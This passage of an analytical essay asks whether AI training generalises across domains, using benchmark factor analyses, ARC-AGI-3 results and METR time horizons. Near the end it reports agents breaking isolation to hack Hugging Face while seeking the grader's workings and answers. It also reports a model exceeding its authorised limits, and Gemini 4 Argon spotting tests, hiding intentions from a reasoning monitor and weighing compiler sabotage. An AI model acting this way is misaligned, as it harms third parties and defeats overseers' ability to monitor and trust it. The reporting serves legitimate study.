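Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that many kinds of good behaviour share a few underlying tendencies. They looked for these the way animal researchers look for *g*, by comparing the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 behaviour tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, so a model's score on one test did little to predict its score on another, as with the children in the 1920s studies of honesty. The average fell to 0.063 when the team removed differences in ability between the models. A single factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance.

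If behaviour does have such a structure, the 53 outside tests are closer to the training than they seem. Refusing to cheat at programming and correcting a false medical claim involve very different subjects, but both depend on honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this as part of their hypothesis. If so, their result shows far transfer between subjects but near transfer between values. They did not test whether training one value also improves others, for example by rewarding only honesty and then measuring fairness.

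A vague tendency such as caution could produce some of the same gains, and the rise in refusals suggests that caution did spread, even to ordinary conversations where it may not belong. But caution can't explain everything, and the trait-trained model seems to have learned something more discriminating. On prompts that neither model refused, it also did better on a test of unnecessary requests for clarification, where an overcautious model should have done worse.

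It is harder to tell whether the model learned the intended value. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a medical program that appeared to detect pneumonia from X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. Every reward in the trait training came from marking criteria, so the training could not distinguish a model that learned to be truthful from one that learned to satisfy the criteria. The tests on real conversations come closest to separating these two goals, and they showed the smallest gains.

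The design of the cheese experiment suits this problem because its two possible values lead to different behavior outside the training. A similar experiment on honesty could train two models on identical examples of truthful reports, but tell one that truth matters because people rely on it and the other that it matters because graders check it. Researchers would then give both models work whose results nobody could verify at the time, and compare their reports with later evidence.

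## What frontier models show in use

Controlled experiments on transfer have mostly used small models and brief training. *Frontier models*, the most capable systems of their time, are much larger and trained for much longer, so they should show whether training on varied tasks produces general reasoning. But outsiders see only the finished model, with no control model to compare it with and no list of the tasks it was trained on.

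### One factor behind many benchmark scores

A new frontier model usually beats its predecessor on most *benchmarks* (standard tests) at once. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that a single factor, the equivalent of *g* for AI models, accounted for about half of the variation in their scores. Tests of science, programming and advanced mathematics all counted towards this factor, with fairly similar weights.

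Half is more than the roughly 40% that *g* explains in humans, but the models came from several years of rapid progress. Separately, Epoch AI compared models' rankings across pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI warns that comparing old models with new ones raises these figures. For example, one benchmark's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order.

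Scores can also rise together without any transfer. Suppose a developer trains three models in turn on ten unrelated skills, and practice in one skill does nothing for the other nine:

| Model | Practice tasks for each skill | Score on each skill |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 30 |
| Second | 2,000 | 45 |
| Third | 4,000 | 60 |

Any two skills are perfectly correlated, and a single factor explains all the variation, yet there is no transfer. To test for transfer, the developer would have to leave one skill out of an increase in training. For example, a fourth model could get 8,000 tasks in each of nine skills and the usual 4,000 in the tenth. If it scored 75 on the nine and 60 on the tenth, nothing would have transferred. A score of 67.5 on the tenth would mean a transfer ratio of 0.5.

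Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves everything, from a "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately. Its evidence for the contingent world is a second, smaller factor. Models with high values on this factor are good at working as agents but worse at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named the factor "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

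This is weak evidence, as Epoch AI says. The second factor is barely distinguishable from noise, and the models at its extremes date from 2024 and 2025. Other researchers disagree on the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study of language models found three and another found one.

Epoch AI gives more weight to how much developers spend on specialised training data, since they would need less of it if practice on one task transferred freely to others. Demand for such data has risen quickly at Scale AI, which supplies several large developers. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that reinforcement learning went from probably less than a quarter of the company's training work to more than half in six months. Chetan Rane, who runs its environments business, said there was proof of some generalisation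 but also "fundamental limitations". He also saw models diverging as companies chose different specialities. Scale AI sells more environments if generalisation is limited, so his opinion isn't neutral. Developers might also buy environments for every industry because they expect the variety itself to produce general reasoning.

### Learning unfamiliar games

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on. The closest thing to this is a collection of games built by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each game as having at least six levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The model can press a few keys or click on a square, but it gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from text should help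 little.

The designers also wanted each game to differ from the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This is a practical use of description length. If each game needs 1,000 lines of code by itself and a 1,000-line program can solve both, the games share nearly everything.

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula, which is roughly:

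game score = sum over completed levels of (level number × (human actions ÷ model's actions)²) ÷ sum of all the level numbers

A separate rule limits how much a model can gain by using fewer actions than people. In a six-level game, the level numbers add up to 21, so a model that completes the first three levels in as many actions as a person scores 6/21, or 29%. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 7%, because the ratio of human to model actions is squared. People lose points in the same way. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so 100% is well above typical human performance.

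Scores rose faster than on almost any earlier test:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at release | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

These results come from 55 *semi-private* games, which the foundation keeps for its own tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation found that once a frontier model understands a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to still need more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

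Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Writing down rules and tracking changes is also useful in programming, so the method could have transferred from code, but the scores alone can't show where the model learned it.

### What the two harnesses test

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what the program around the model lets it remember. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long.

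OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness it examined in July discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again from a list of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

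Neither harness includes instructions on how to play, so Astra still had to discover the rules for itself to score 99.9%. The Provider Adapter is the more natural comparison with human players, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness also requires the model to write notes good enough to replace its own memory. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should be able to do this, and it uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies.

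The comparison most favourable to OpenAI sets Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made this comparison. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

TNW also notes that Astra, with its reasoning setting at "none", scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter but 35.2% in the Standard harness. A model at that setting should have little private reasoning to lose, so keeping the reasoning can't fully explain the gap. How each harness handles a long record probably matters too.

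Some of the skill may therefore have existed before the scores showed it. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with 30.16% in the official test. The company ran the test itself, presumably on the public games, since ARC Prize keeps the others private. *DiG-bench* (2026) found a similar gap in an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by rewriting five public games as text, with short strings in place of the grid. The model completed every level, whereas frontier models of that generation had scored below 1% on the originals. The text versions didn't match the originals exactly, and the paper didn't reproduce the test of efficiency. Even so, the first scores probably understated how well models could discover rules, and the later rise partly reflects better vision and memory.

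### Training on similar games

Developers can also raise a score by training on tasks that resemble the test. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the foundation's two earlier tests, which used static grid puzzles. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the correct ones, repeating this until it has millions. The foundation's evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3, which matched numbers to the test's colours, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, even though the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention the test. The model had evidently seen a good deal of material from the test, though this doesn't show that Google trained on it deliberately.

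Developers have had access to the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 since its release. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after that and may have been trained on those games. Astra came out later still. Its score on the semi-private games can't come from memorising them if the foundation has kept them secret, but OpenAI could have trained it on thousands of invented games with the same grid and controls. Its score would then be closer to the XLand result, in which agents learned to handle new games from a familiar family. ARC-AGI-3's rule against games sharing too much code makes this harder, because practice on one game should help only a little with the next.

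In OpenAI's one example from outside the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. That data could still have included a great deal about the original Slay the Spire, so this is another case of fairly near transfer.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim the model is generally intelligent. In these games the same action always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. The result is good evidence that a frontier model can quickly learn a small, unfamiliar world, but much weaker evidence about its ability in contract law, where the rules are partly a matter of opinion.

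### Why computer use fell behind

If reasoning transferred freely, progress should be fairly even across domains. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compares domains using a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software.

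| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use would take nearly two years to reach the level software had already reached. METR describes it as about two years behind. The gap therefore looks temporary, and METR found no domain in which progress was clearly levelling off.

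These estimates are rough because METR often had only an overall score for each model and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It also had few benchmarks for domains in which models do badly, and existing benchmarks tend to be cheap to run and easy to score, which also makes them easy to train on. METR later measured much longer horizons for software, including one of at least 16 hours for a model it added in May 2026, but it hasn't given matching figures for the other domains. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

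Computer use is a revealing test because most people find it easy. Epoch AI reports that the median task in the OSWorld benchmark takes a person less than two minutes. People completed about 73% of the tasks, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Poor vision is part of the reason, and OSWorld's designers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But METR found a similar gap on the WebArena benchmark, where models could read web pages as text, so vision may not explain the whole gap.

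In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel proposes another cause. Computer use meets the usual condition for reinforcement learning, because a program can easily check results such as whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop. But it lacks *grindability*, the ability to repeat a task thousands of times under identical conditions. Developers can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of a software project, but they can't send a thousand agents to buy the same thing on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. They have to build copies of shops, email programs and office software instead, which takes a lot of work.

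Patel's argument bears on transfer. If practice in code made models good at computer use, grindability should matter less. People who can program an online shop can generally also buy something from one. If models need a simulator for each new domain, as he thinks, then progress depends on what developers can simulate. He lists tasks that they can't, such as winning a court case, building a business or trading profitably for long. Each attempt changes the world, the result may take years, and nobody can rerun the same election many times to compare speeches.

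Patel mentions two other causes of the slow progress in computer use: models see far less visual material in pre-training, and video quickly fills their memory. Both would slow progress even if reasoning transferred perfectly. He also expects the problem to shrink once models can build accurate copies of applications by themselves. Success at that point would show that developers had covered one more domain, but it would be little evidence about the domains they can't copy.

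Patel finds another reason for doubt in Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to work with long ones. He asks why skill should carry over from office exercises to founding a company if it doesn't reliably carry over from short tasks to long ones of the same kind. He concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark.

Later results are still uneven, and the model ranked first overall is not the best at everything. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that in autumn 2026 Google claimed its new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led in nearly every category, including coding and office work. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, also ranked Carbon first overall. But Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) notes that Carbon came first on only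 four of the nine tests in the ranking. It was behind Claude Opus 5.5 in programming and behind three other companies' models in office work. Carbon's overall lead over the next model was a single point, so such differences may be small.

### Learning within a session

Patel fairly presents the developers' reply to his argument. A model may need vastly more examples than a person during training, but it is trained once and then used billions of times. Users need it to learn quickly from the instructions, documents and feedback it is given. People often take six months to become useful in a new job. If a model could keep six months of experience in its working memory, it could learn the job without changing its weights, and nobody would need to build a simulator of that job.

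Results on ARC-AGI-3 offer some support for this. Astra learned dozens of games by playing them, using fewer actions than people typically needed. The harness results also suggest that much of what held earlier models back was how they stored their experience, which engineers can improve without a new kind of training.

But the games are an easy case for learning within a session, because every action gets an immediate response and a player can usually undo a mistake or start again. A candidate for office gets only one result, after months of campaigning, and never finds out which decision made the difference. Learning from so little evidence also depends on prior knowledge that practice on games doesn't supply, such as how voters tend to react to a scandal.

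Patel adds that a model loses whatever it learns in a session when the session ends, unless developers find a way to put it back into the model. He estimates that companies already use between 30% and 50% of their computing power to serve users. That work exposes models to real organisations and real mistakes, but he thinks it currently does almost nothing to improve them. This limits the models' usefulness more than their reasoning, since a model that has to relearn a job every session can still be a general reasoner.

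### Good character in conversation, bad behaviour by agents

OpenAI's released models have improved on the company's own measure of good conduct. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested several frontier models with conversations about truthfulness and other traits, and OpenAI's scores rose substantially from o3 (April 2025) to GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 Thinking (April 2026). The team also reports that OpenAI models trained on a lot of health data do especially well on tests of safety and good behaviour, which fits the result of its health-only experiment.

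The rise is ambiguous in the same way as the benchmark scores. The team's controlled experiment shows that training in good traits can spread, but OpenAI may also have given each new model more practice in every trait it measures. The link with health data has no control either. Behaviour also seems to have a weaker common factor than ability. The team's behaviour tests correlated far less closely with one another than Epoch AI's benchmarks did, though Epoch AI's models varied more in age and ability.

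In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and to a lesser extent to steal the answers.

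The agents' skills worked against a real company, and whatever restraint they had learned did not stop them. This is the pattern Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. METR's account of the motive also resembles the reward-seeking that *Physics of RL* predicts from training in many environments. But one incident isn't enough to establish the cause. The test called for hacking, so the agents may have treated a real target as part of the exercise, as Hacker Opus did with prompts that mentioned a grader. The barriers between the agents also failed, and better ones might have prevented the attack regardless of the agents' motives.

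Models can behave better on average and still cause more serious incidents. In a hypothetical case, agents overstep their limits in one of every 10,000 tasks, and a new model cuts this to one in 100,000. If the number of tasks grows from one million to 100 million, incidents rise from 100 to 1,000. A more capable agent can also do more damage each time. In addition, the trait scores come from conversations, while these failures came from agents using tools, so good behaviour may not have carried over from conversation to tool use. OpenAI's experiment with documents about well-behaved AI found a similar gap.

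Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, so newer models don't necessarily behave better. But OpenAI found the problem before the model reached the public, as Byrnes's critics expected developers to do.

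It is unclear how far the tests of Google's autumn models can be trusted. Google says that Carbon takes fewer shortcuts, exploits fewer loopholes and makes fewer unsupported claims than earlier models, and it said similar things about Gemini 4 Argon, released shortly before. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Argon invents facts less often and is very good at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input. But he finds that it recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did, and the evidence on how much this affects its behaviour is mixed. Argon can often hide its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

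In one passage of its reasoning, Argon considered sabotaging a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, and decided against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." The model made the right choice, but its reason would no longer apply if nobody were going to write such a paper. Its score for good behaviour would be the same if it had refused out of concern for the people who use the software.

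### Undisclosed training data

None of these observations can establish transfer, because developers don't disclose what their models trained on. Google published 14 pages about Argon as a model and 217 about its safety, but Mowshowitz found only the usual general description of its data sources. Epoch AI's proposed test has the same problem, because people outside a company can't choose a subject that is unusual for a model without knowing what it trained on.

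In OpenAI's launch announcement, Niko Grupen, who heads applied research at Harvey, a company that makes AI for law firms, praised Astra for pointing out unsupported assumptions and distinguishing documents from established records. Little can be concluded from his impression, because although we would hope to see very similar behaviour if a habit of checking each step had transferred from algebra to contract law, a model that had practised on 50,000 legal exercises would probably make the same impression.

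Developers could settle some of this without publishing their data. If a developer named a few kinds of work it had deliberately left out of a model's later training, outsiders could test the model on that work and compare it with the previous version. They could run the same test for honesty if the developer named situations in which it had never rewarded honesty.
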